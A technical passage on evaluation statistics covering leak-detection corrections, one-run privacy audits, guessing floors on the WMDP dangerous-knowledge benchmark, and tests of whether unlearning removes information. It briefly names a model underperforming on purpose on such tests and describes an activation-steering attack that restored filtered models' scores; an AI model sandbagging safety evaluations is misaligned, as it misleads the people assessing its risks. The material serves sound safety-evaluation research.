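Requiring several right answers makes it less likely that lucky guesses will be called a leak. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) calculates that random guessing gets five independent four-option questions all right about 0.1% of the time. Five right answers to the same repeated question are much weaker evidence of a leak, because a model may guess the same way every time. For example, a model that always picks the longest option will get all five right if that option is correct.

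*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a series of independent trials. With five options, random guessing gets at least six of ten trials right only 0.6% of the time. But this figure applies only if each guess is independent of the others. Shuffling the options helps if the model tends to pick a certain position, such as "C", but not if it tends to pick a certain wording.

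### Testing many candidates

Testing many different items creates a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator tests 5,000 candidates against 5,000 controls at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and none of the candidates is a member. The test will produce five leak claims on average, and at least one about 97% of the time. If the evaluator publishes only the most striking one, readers can't tell that it was the best of 5,000.

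The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false claim by the number of candidates. To keep that chance at 5% across 250 candidates, the evaluator must test each one at 0.02%. This is the lowest rate that can be established with 5,000 controls, so an evaluator with that many controls and more than 250 candidates could never make a claim. Cooper and colleagues calculate that they would need about five million controls to keep the chance of any false claim at 0.1% across all 5,000 of their Wikipedia passages.

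An evaluator who wants a list of probable leaks can usually tolerate a few errors in it. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it. The evaluator sorts the $J$ candidates by $p$-value and looks for the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest $p$-value satisfies

$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{r\,\delta}{J}$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. They then claim that the model memorized the first $r$ candidates.

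For example, suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 candidates and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%. If the 50th smallest $p$-value is 0.005, they can call all 50 candidates leaks, because $50 \times 0.1 / 1{,}000 = 0.005$. Even if almost all the candidates were non-members, only about five would get a $p$-value that low by luck, which is 10% of 50. With only 99 controls, no $p$-value could be below 0.01, so the procedure would have to call at least 100 candidates leaks or none.

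The procedure doesn't work for every kind of dependence between $p$-values, and the $p$-values here are dependent because an unusually low-scoring set of controls lowers all of them at once. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that the limit still holds for conformal tests if the scores have no ties and the non-members are independent of one another and of the controls. But it holds on average over possible sets of controls, and in their simulations an evaluator with one particular set could exceed it unless the set was very large. They also provide a stricter version that stays within the limit for at least 90% of evaluators.

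### Auditing by counted guesses

A developer can avoid the search for matching controls by deciding at random which items to train on. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use this to check claims of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data has little effect on what a training procedure produces. A procedure $M$ satisfies the guarantee if, for any datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one person's data and any set of possible results $S$,

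$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\varepsilon = 0$ means that the person's data makes no difference. The $\delta$ term is a tiny allowance for cases where the guarantee fails. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the model and adding random noise during training.

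A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, but the proof may contain a mistake, or the code may not match its assumptions. An audit estimates a lower limit from what the trained model reveals. If the lower limit is above the upper one, something is wrong. Earlier audits needed hundreds of training runs, which made them too expensive for large models.

Steinke and colleagues flip a coin for each of $m$ canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data. They train the model once and score every canary. An auditor who doesn't know the coin flips then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones weren't, and may skip those in between. The researchers then count the correct guesses.

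The guessing floor is exactly 50%, because a coin decided each answer. Differential privacy limits how far above this the auditor can get. Before training, the odds that a canary is in the data are 1 to 1. Leaving $\delta$ aside, nothing in the model can multiply those odds by more than $e^\varepsilon$, so the chance that a guess is right is at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. For $r$ guesses, of which $W$ are right,

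$$\Pr[W \ge v] \le \Pr\!\left[\text{Binomial}\!\left(r, \frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1}\right) \ge v\right]$$

plus a small term that depends on $\delta$. Earlier researchers had already tested many canaries in one run, but they had to assume that the guesses behaved like independent trials. The main contribution of Steinke and colleagues is a proof that the binomial bound holds without this assumption.

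Suppose the auditor gets 65 out of 100 guesses right. Coin flips would do this well only 0.18% of the time, so the model almost certainly reveals something about which canaries it trained on. To measure how much, the auditor finds the largest $\varepsilon$ that the result rules out. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.26, each guess would have at most a 56.4% chance of being right, and the auditor would get 65 or more right at most 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.26.

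If the developer had promised $\varepsilon = 1$, this result would be consistent with the promise, which allows about 73 right guesses out of 100 on average, but wouldn't confirm it, because a better auditor might have got 90 right. The bound also depends on the number of guesses. Getting 650 right out of 1,000 would raise it from 0.26 to 0.51, because luck is less likely to produce a 65% success rate over 1,000 guesses than over 100.

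The audit's result applies to the training procedure, not to any particular canary. An auditor who recognized 30 canaries with certainty and tossed a coin for the other 70 would also get about 65 right.

Steinke and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers with 5,000 canaries:

| $\varepsilon$ guaranteed by the proof | Highest average share of right guesses allowed | Lower limit on $\varepsilon$ from the audit |
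|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

None of the audits contradicted the proofs. But the auditor in these tests could see every step of training and insert artificial examples designed to be easy to detect. When the auditor could add only ordinary images and see only the finished model, the limits were weaker, and they weakened further as the rest of the training data grew. An outsider who questions a finished chatbot is in an even worse position.

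The researchers also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result for each model. As they acknowledge, this is multiple testing on the same data, so their confidence is somewhat below the stated 95%. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the number of guesses on one set of canaries and running the audit on another.

Even with ideal data, the audit's lower limit can fall well below the true $\varepsilon$. In one simulated case, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 gave a lower limit of 2.7 when the true $\varepsilon$ was 4.4. Making more guesses reduces the role of luck but forces the auditor to include canaries they are less sure about. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) confirms that the method can't always reach the true value, however carefully the auditor tunes it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tries to get more information from a single run by proving that the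 canaries' scores approximately follow a bell curve and using that in the calculation.

Small audits can miss even a complete failure of privacy. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) used 200 canaries and 100 guesses to check an algorithm that was supposed to satisfy $\varepsilon = 4$. To test the audit, the researchers switched off the noise that protects privacy, and all 100 guesses were right. This still wasn't enough to reject $\varepsilon = 4$, because that guarantee allows each guess a 98.2% chance of being right, and at that rate 100 correct guesses in a row would happen about one time in six. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the auditor would have needed at least 166 guesses, all of them right, to reject the guarantee at the usual 5% level.

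## Measuring dangerous knowledge with questions that can be guessed

Steinke and colleagues could fix the guessing floor by tossing coins, but an evaluator who asks a model about dangerous biology can't. People wrote the questions and all the options, and their writing habits can help a model that lacks the knowledge score far above chance.

### The WMDP benchmark

A widely used test of dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a public set of questions with four options each. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000. It is a proxy because the questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is close to dangerous information, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology,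 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues compare the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and take the most probable letter as its answer. This method produces an answer to every question, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Li and colleagues treat 25% as the score for random guessing.

They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Guessable questions strengthen the second half of this argument, because a model that knows very little could get a middling score. A low score is still good evidence of ignorance unless the model is underperforming on purpose, since cues in the questions mostly raise scores.

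To check whether WMDP is a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, which supports using the proxy. But the same process produced both sets of questions, so the withheld ones probably contain the same cues.

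### Subtracting the guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest with a success rate of $g$, the guessing floor. Its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

The second expression is the chance-corrected score. It is 0 for a model that scores at the floor and 1 for a perfect one. With a floor of 25%, an accuracy of 40% becomes a corrected score of 0.2.

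*ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of intuition about training machine-learning models, gives some support to this know-or-guess assumption. It rebuilt the same questions with two, three, five and ten options, and the formula closely fitted the accuracy of all four models tested. The fit looks somewhat better than it is because it included the case of a single option, where accuracy is 100% by definition.

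The formula treats partial knowledge as a smaller amount of full knowledge. A model that always rules out two of the four options and guesses between the other two has an accuracy of 50% and a corrected score of 33%, although it can't identify any correct answer without guessing.

The correction matters most for scores near the floor. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, applied it to a commercial model that picks an option without generating text. The model's score fell from 85.2% to 80.2% on WMDP's biology questions, and from 36.6% to 19.5% on one set of practical research questions. They calculated the floor separately for each question because the number of options ranged from two to ten. If two models have the same floor on a test, the correction never changes which one is ahead, but it can greatly change how far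 ahead it seems.

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much correcting for guessing can change a headline result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find training documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained one model from scratch without those documents and another on unfiltered data. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 ± 0.4% of WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 ± 0.4%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. They reported this 2.9-point drop as a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline.

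The relative reduction is the drop in accuracy divided by the unfiltered model's margin above the floor, $(a_0 - a_1)/(a_0 - g)$. If the reported errors are independent standard errors, they carry through as follows:

| Assumed floor | Unfiltered model above floor | Filtered model above floor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 33.7 points | 30.8 points | 9% ± 2 |
| 20% (illustrative) | 13.7 points | 10.8 points | 21% ± 4 |
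| 25% (Chen and colleagues) | 8.7 points | 5.8 points | 33% ± 6 |
| 30% (illustrative) | 3.7 points | 0.8 points | 78% ± 11 |

The drop is 2.9 points in every row, about five times its standard error, so filtering almost certainly lowered the score. The floor determines whether filtering removed a fifth of the model's measurable knowledge or most of it. The 20% and 30% floors are only examples, but both are plausible, since the real floor can be above or below 25% and could be as high as about 30.8%, the filtered model's score.

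The calculation also assumes that both models guess equally well. A model that has read less about weapons may be worse at spotting implausible options, in which case some of the 2.9 points would reflect weaker guessing. Chen and colleagues were right to correct for chance, since the raw 9% understates the effect under any plausible guessing floor, but the 33% is less certain than its small sampling error suggests.

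### How much the options give away

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program that always picks the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. If the floor were 25%, the program's score corrected for guessing would be 28%. The right answer is often the longest, probably because question writers add qualifications to it so that nobody can dispute it, and take less care over the wrong ones.

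They then measured choices-only accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly when it sees the options but not the question. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Random guessing would produce about 20 such questions ($1{,}273 \times 0.25^3 \approx 20$). If the models had their actual accuracies but their correct answers were independent of each other, the expected number would be about 179. The models evidently respond to many of the same cues.

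The models could also have memorized the benchmark, which has been public since March 2024. But Llama 3.3's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, and it had the highest choices-only accuracy of the three.

The cybersecurity questions may have a similar weakness. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed facts from a model and then tried to restore them by fine-tuning it on different facts from the same field. Accuracy rose on 21 of the questions they analysed. The right answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions (52%) and in one of the other seven (14%). This suggests that some of the "restored" knowledge was better guessing, but a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

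One of their examples asks what the "max_len" setting does in LibFuzzer, a program for finding software bugs. The right answer, that it sets the maximum length of a test input, can be guessed from the setting's name. A choices-only test would miss this cue because the name appears in the question.

The position of the right answer can also help a model guess. *RippleBench* (2025) generated a large set of new questions from the topics in WMDP's biology section, and C is the right answer to 44.1% of them. Shuffling the options removes this cue, but it doesn't make a model's guesses random. When the commercial model that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares tested was unsure about a cybersecurity question, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, although that option was right only 21.8% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

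Reordering the answer options changed the model's answer to 37.4% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with 9.2% when the identical prompt was repeated four times. Overall accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between the orders. A stable accuracy score can therefore include many correct answers that the model would give only when the options are in a particular order, and these are poor evidence that it knows the fact.

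### After removing the easiest questions

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models answered blind and called the remaining 868 the robust set. They used it to test their data filters, which remove text about dual-use biology (biology with both legitimate and harmful applications) before training. Each of their models has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter drops every document that contains at least two terms from a list, while the weak filter uses a classifier to keep some of these documents in the last stage of training.

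| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

With a floor of 25%, the strong filter removes 46% of the unfiltered model's corrected score on the full set and 47% on the robust set, so the estimated benefit of filtering hardly changes. The weak filter moves ahead of the strong one on the robust set, but only by about seven questions, well within sampling error.

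More surprisingly, the strong filter lowered accuracy on the shortcut questions by 24 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust questions. Removing biology text from the models' training should have made little difference if they answered the shortcut questions purely through test-taking skill. The shortcut questions may be about better-known facts. A model may also need some biology to answer them without seeing the question.

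*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) offers evidence for the second explanation. In its experiments, models invented a question that would fit the options and then answered it. On two general knowledge tests, they were about as accurate this way as when they saw the options alone, and they got many of the same questions right with both methods. Replacing the invented question with a random one lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons. A model that works out the missing question and answers it is using knowledge, so subtracting all of its choices-only accuracy would remove some of the knowledge the evaluator wants to measure.

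Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that familiarity with the field also helps models guess. They trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology, hoping to make the models more ignorant, but scores on tests of dangerous knowledge often went up. False statements shouldn't teach a model the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biological language and better at exploiting cues.

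The floor on the robust set is probably also above 25%. Llama 3.3 answered 696 questions correctly blind. Subtracting the 405 removed questions, which all three models got right, leaves 291 right answers to the 868 robust questions, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. These rates probably understate how well another model of similar ability would do, because the three models got some of the 405 removed questions right by luck.

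If the floor is 33.5%, the strong filter removed 88% of the corrected score, and the filtered model retains almost no knowledge of the tested facts. If the floor is 25%, it retains about half of the unfiltered model's knowledge. Llama 3.3 is ten times the size of these models and probably better at guessing, so 33.5% may be too high for them. Evaluators should measure choices-only accuracy separately for each model and report the corrected score under both floors. The true amount of knowledge probably lies between the two results.

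*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses a variant of this test that pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that relies on the question should then score at chance, and any accuracy above chance must come from the options. The prompt still looks normal, whereas some models may handle a prompt without a question badly for reasons unrelated to guessing.

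A filtered model could also score low because it is unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning two models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that might teach dangerous biology. Accuracy on the robust set rose by about two points for both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model. The gap between them stayed at about ten points, so lack of practice doesn't explain it. But the two-point gain from practice was nearly as large as the entire drop in Anthropic's experiment.

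### When the format changes the ranking

An evaluator can also use cloze scoring, which hides the list of options from the model and scores each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues did this for 1,076 biology questions, leaving out those that make sense only with the options in view, such as questions with "all of the above". They gave the model the question followed by one possible answer, recorded the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and repeated this for the other three. The answer with the highest average counted as the model's choice. The model can't compare the options or use their relative lengths to guess, and averaging keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens.

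Changing the question format reversed the ranking of two safeguards, filtering and circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual pattern of internal activity. Models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtered ones on ordinary multiple choice, which made circuit breaking look like the better safeguard. With cloze scoring, the filtered models scored slightly lower, at about chance level.

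The reversal probably occurs because the two safeguards damage different abilities. Chance correction can't explain it, since subtracting the same floor from two scores preserves their order. A filtered model keeps some of its ability to guess, because it can still read four options and look for the most plausible. Circuit breaking disrupts how the model processes biological text, including the options. O'Brien and colleagues saw this when they put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Filtered models used it to answer correctly, while models with circuit breaking often couldn't.

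The two formats measure different things, so neither ranking is simply wrong. Cloze scoring seems better for estimating what a model knows without help. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the model. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores. But a safeguard that prevents a model from using scientific papers is valuable if an attacker can supply them.

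The format also affected the results of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores considerably but not their cloze scores. Changes tuned on 32 questions can't contain the answers to hundreds of others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack found a general trick for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who used only that format might have concluded that the filters had left dangerous knowledge behind.

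Cloze scoring still needs its own estimate of the guessing rate, because one answer may be more probable than the others simply for being better written or using more common words. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) measures this effect with an answer-only baseline, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without the question. Ideally, this baseline would score close to random guessing. If it scores 35%, then 35% is the guessing rate to subtract.

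### Penalties, open answers and longer lists

Teachers have long tried to discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. In the usual scheme for questions with four options, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and a blank earns nothing. A random guess then scores zero on average, because $\tfrac14 \times 1 - \tfrac34 \times \tfrac13 = 0$.

If the model answers every question, the penalty is equivalent to chance correction, because the average mark is $a - (1-a)/3$, which equals $(a - 0.25)/0.75$. It therefore has the same weakness, and always choosing the longest option on WMDP's biology questions would still earn 28% of the marks. The penalty makes a difference only if the model can leave questions blank and has an incentive to do so. Kalai and colleagues pointed out that current tests reward guessing instead.

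*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends this and two other methods from education. A model can state a probability for each option, or cross out the options it is sure are wrong. Both give credit for partial knowledge, which an ordinary score does not separate from luck. These methods suit tests of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They are riskier in tests of dangerous knowledge. If a model leaves a question blank when it is 60% sure, its score will understate its knowledge, and a user could still get the answer by telling it to guess.

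Balepur and colleagues prefer to drop the options and have the model write a short answer. A model is usually unlikely to guess a specific right answer, and open questions are closer to what a real user would ask. They also test whether the model can recall an answer rather than only recognize it. Sondej and Yang tried one unlearning method that stopped a model from producing harmful answers but left it able to recognize them among four options, which they consider much less harmful.

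Open-ended answers need a grader, and a lenient grader raises the score a model can get without knowing the answer. *FUSE*, a framework for comparing dangerous capabilities (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to judge how usable harmful answers were. On a 100-point scale, its scores averaged 18.4 points higher than those of three human experts. An evaluator can measure this effect by giving the grader fluent answers known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts.

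Some questions list several statements and give credit only if the model selects all the correct ones and no others. Grading them requires no human or AI grader. If there are $n$ statements and the model flips a coin for each, it gets the question right with probability $1/2^n$. The Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, uses this format with four to ten statements per question, so the chance of guessing correctly ranges from 6.25% with four statements to about 0.1% with ten.

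Cues raise this floor as well. If the model judges each statement independently, its chance of getting the whole question right is its success rate per statement multiplied by itself $n$ times:

| Success rate per statement | 4 statements | 7 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 6.25% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% | 35% |

A model that could judge 70% of statements correctly from the wording alone would get about 24% of the shortest questions right, roughly what random guessing scores on WMDP. A predictable number of correct statements also helps a guesser. If exactly two out of four are always correct, a guesser who knows this succeeds one time in six. Test writers should vary the number and, as with single-answer tests, run a version without the question.

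The last row of the table shows that someone who is right about 90% of the individual statements gets only about a third of the ten-statement questions right. A low score can therefore hide a good deal of knowledge, which is a serious drawback of this format in a safety test.

### A guessing rate for each question

All the corrections so far use one floor for the whole test. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, models each question separately. Jin and colleagues use a version in which the probability that model $T$ answers question $i$ correctly is

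$$P_{i,T} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-(\theta_T - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $c$ is the guessing rate, fixed at 0.25. This is the know-or-guess formula, except that the chance of knowing the answer depends on how the model's ability compares with the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model knows the answer half the time and is right 62.5% of the time.

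This method improves on simple chance correction by giving more weight to right answers that are unlikely to be guesses. If a weak model gets a very hard question right, the formula treats the answer as mostly luck and barely raises the model's ability estimate. The method also gives a standard error for each estimate.

Jin and colleagues calculate difficulty from $p_i$, the share of their 12 commercial models that answered the question correctly:

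$$b_i = \ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i - 0.25}$$

The difficulty has no finite value when $p_i$ is 25% or lower, so the researchers replaced any such rate with 25.1%, which gives a difficulty of 6.6. With only 12 models, the difficulty jumps from 2.1 for a question that four models got right to 6.6 for one that three got right. But the ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers left each model out of the difficulty calculation in turn.

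A fixed guessing rate of 0.25 doesn't account for the problem found in WMDP. Suppose a question's correct option is also its longest, and this clue helps half of the models that don't know the answer get it right. The formula would estimate that a third of those models know the answer. It makes the opposite error when a tempting wrong option pushes success below 25%, because it can't distinguish a misleading question from a very hard one.

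Estimating a guessing rate for every question would solve this in principle, but 12 models provide far too little data to do so for Jin and colleagues' 3,773 questions. An evaluator could instead show several models only the answer options, without the question, and set each question's guessing rate by how often they choose correctly. This would overcorrect where models use knowledge to choose the right option, but it would separate questions that are easy to guess from the rest.

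Refusals cause a different error, because Jin and colleagues count empty replies as wrong, while the formula assumes that a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Under simple chance correction, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70%, and its estimated knowledge would be the correct 60%. If it returned nothing for a random fifth of the questions, it would score 56%, and the estimate would fall to 41%.

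Their question bank is also mostly ordinary science from existing tests, including Chinese college entrance exams. Only 304 questions are in a hazard-specific category. The models ranked in a similar order on those questions and on the full bank, with a correlation of 0.93. But 11 of the 12 models were less accurate on the hazard questions, so the full score overstates how much most of the models know about hazards.

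### Experts as a yardstick

Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts, and some 2026 reports give this comparison more weight than the comparison with random guessing. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert reference score for each of its four biology knowledge tests. Beam, an open-weight model, scored 52% on the 107 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.1% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, it scored 61%, compared with an expert reference of 31%.

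Random guessing can't explain these gaps. Even if every virology question had only four statements, guessing would score 6.25%, and the corrected scores would be 49% for Beam and 16% for the experts. Models may be better than people at using cues, so the gap in knowledge could be smaller than the gap in scores. An expert baseline includes the experts' own guesses, but it doesn't measure how well someone without the knowledge would do, so it isn't a guessing floor.

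The experts' scores are low partly because one mistaken statement makes the whole answer wrong. Their scores are much lower on World-Class Biology, a test with written answers, where 14% beats the average biologist with a PhD. A jury of three language models gave Beam 37.9% on that test. There is almost no risk that the result reflects lucky guesses, but it depends on whether the jury grades as strictly as the biologists' graders did.

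Expert comparisons also appear in Anthropic's safety assessments. *Section 2*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a virology score of 57.4% against an expert baseline of 22.1%. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card also covers experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model and trials of how much it improves people's work. Anthropic judged, with some acknowledged uncertainty, that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

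WMDP scores still appear without correction for guessing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives raw accuracy for an open coding model and three competitors. The coding model scored 78.1 ± 2.3% on the biology questions, the lowest of the four. The report uses the scores to argue that the model is no more dangerous than comparable ones, and correcting all four scores with the same guessing floor wouldn't change their ranking. But the choice of floor creates more uncertainty about how much the model knows than the 2.3-point margin does. The corrected score is 71% with a floor of 25%, the rate for random guessing, and 56% with a floor of 50%, which is about what larger models score when they see only the answer options.

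Some developers also train on the benchmark. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, and included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training data. They sensibly measured the result on other tests. A model trained this way could answer WMDP questions from memory, and no correction for guessing would reveal it.

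Knowledge scores can also exceed expert levels without showing that a model helps a novice. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific background five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory task. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero on a marking scheme designed by experts. The trial was small, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But the task had no answer options, so participants couldn't score by recognizing the right answer or picking the longest one.

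## Testing whether a model has really unlearned something

A developer who finds that a model knows too much about biological weapons can try to make it forget, then repeat the test to see how far the score has fallen. The aim is a score no higher than that of a model that never had the knowledge. Many studies assume such a model would score 25% on four-option questions, but a model that was not trained on the material to be forgotten can score well above 25% if it learned some of the answers elsewhere or can guess them.

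### What a model that never learned would score

WMDP comes with collections of documents on biology and cybersecurity for developers to use as forget sets. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether these documents cover what WMDP's questions test. They searched the documents for words of seven or more characters from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

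A document can share a word with an answer without teaching that answer. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged only one to be genuine. In one of the others, the answer mentioned a special character in a password, and the matching document used the word "specially" in a passage about graphics memory. If one match in five were genuine, the documents would teach about 9% of the questions. Hu and colleagues put the realistic figure at 10–15%.

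Five questions are too few for so precise an estimate. The true share of genuine matches could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, so the documents might teach the answers to almost none of the cybersecurity questions or to as many as a third. The search also missed answers made up only of short words. Still, the search suggests that a model retrained without these documents would keep much of its cybersecurity score.

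The right target therefore depends on what the developer wants to remove. If the aim is to remove the influence of those documents, a fall to 25% is too large, because the model has lost other knowledge too. If the aim is a model that can't help with a cyberattack, it doesn't matter where the knowledge came from. Hu and colleagues' unlearning method, which targets the content of the documents, lowered the cybersecurity score by only three to five points. RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text, lowered the score much more by disrupting the whole subject.

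Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, estimated a target for the second aim. They rated a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 of them tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that has forgotten only dangerous material should answer those 20 as well as before. Their model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, had scored 58% on the whole test before unlearning, so they calculated

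$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

The harmless questions tend to be basic, so the model probably knew more than 58% of them. If it knew all 20, the target would be 37%.

After unlearning, their model scored 37%, at the top of this range. This is weak evidence that the method stops in the right place, because they had set training to stop once accuracy fell below 38%. The 25% they assumed for the dangerous questions is also uncertain, since cues can raise a guesser's score. If a model without the knowledge could guess 35% of those questions correctly, the target would be between 39% and 45%, and a score of 37% would suggest the model had also lost some harmless knowledge.

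No other source can supply the answers to questions about invented facts, but a model may still be able to guess them. The best-known set of such questions is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which covers 200 imaginary authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B could answer at least 63% of the multiple-choice questions without any training on the authors. Their example format has six options per question, so random guessing would score 17%. One question asks how a novelist uses her Chilean background. The five wrong options give her themes from Italy, Japan, Egypt, Russia and Australia, and each includes wording that labels its content a mistake. Easley and Farquhar discarded all the questions that the model could guess.

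For open-ended answers too, the target is the score of a model retrained without the material, which isn't necessarily zero. Hu and colleagues tested knowledge of Harry Potter chapters by measuring the average probability a model gave to the right answer. It was 0.594 for a model trained on the chapters and 0.289 for one retrained without them. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, brought it down to 0.030, far below the target, though this could be mistaken for the most thorough forgetting. It also lowered the model's score on material it was meant to keep from 0.669 to 0.196. Another of their tests measured overlap with the true text of book passages inserted into the Hubble models. The trained model scored 0.197 and the retrained one 0.169, a gap so small that the test can barely distinguish good unlearning methods from useless ones.

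### Retraining on some facts and asking for others

A model can reach the target score and still hold the information, if unlearning has only taught it to stop giving the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test for this. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data said so. If unlearning has removed the date, nobody should be able to tell from the finished weights which year the model originally learned. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning,

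$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts. They choose facts that can't be guessed from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. The retraining may bring back the remaining facts if the model had only learned to withhold them, but it shouldn't help if they are gone. Earlier researchers retrained models on all the forgotten facts and counted how many steps it took to relearn them. Any model would learn facts that way, so the count means little unless the evaluator knows how long a model takes to learn them for the first time.

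They used four sets of facts:

| Dataset | Content | Why one fact shouldn't reveal another |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | The options are only a few years apart |
| MMLU | A broad exam of general knowledge | Retraining and testing use different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions | The researchers dropped similar questions and ones that test skills |
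| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their birth years | A program chose the names and years at random |

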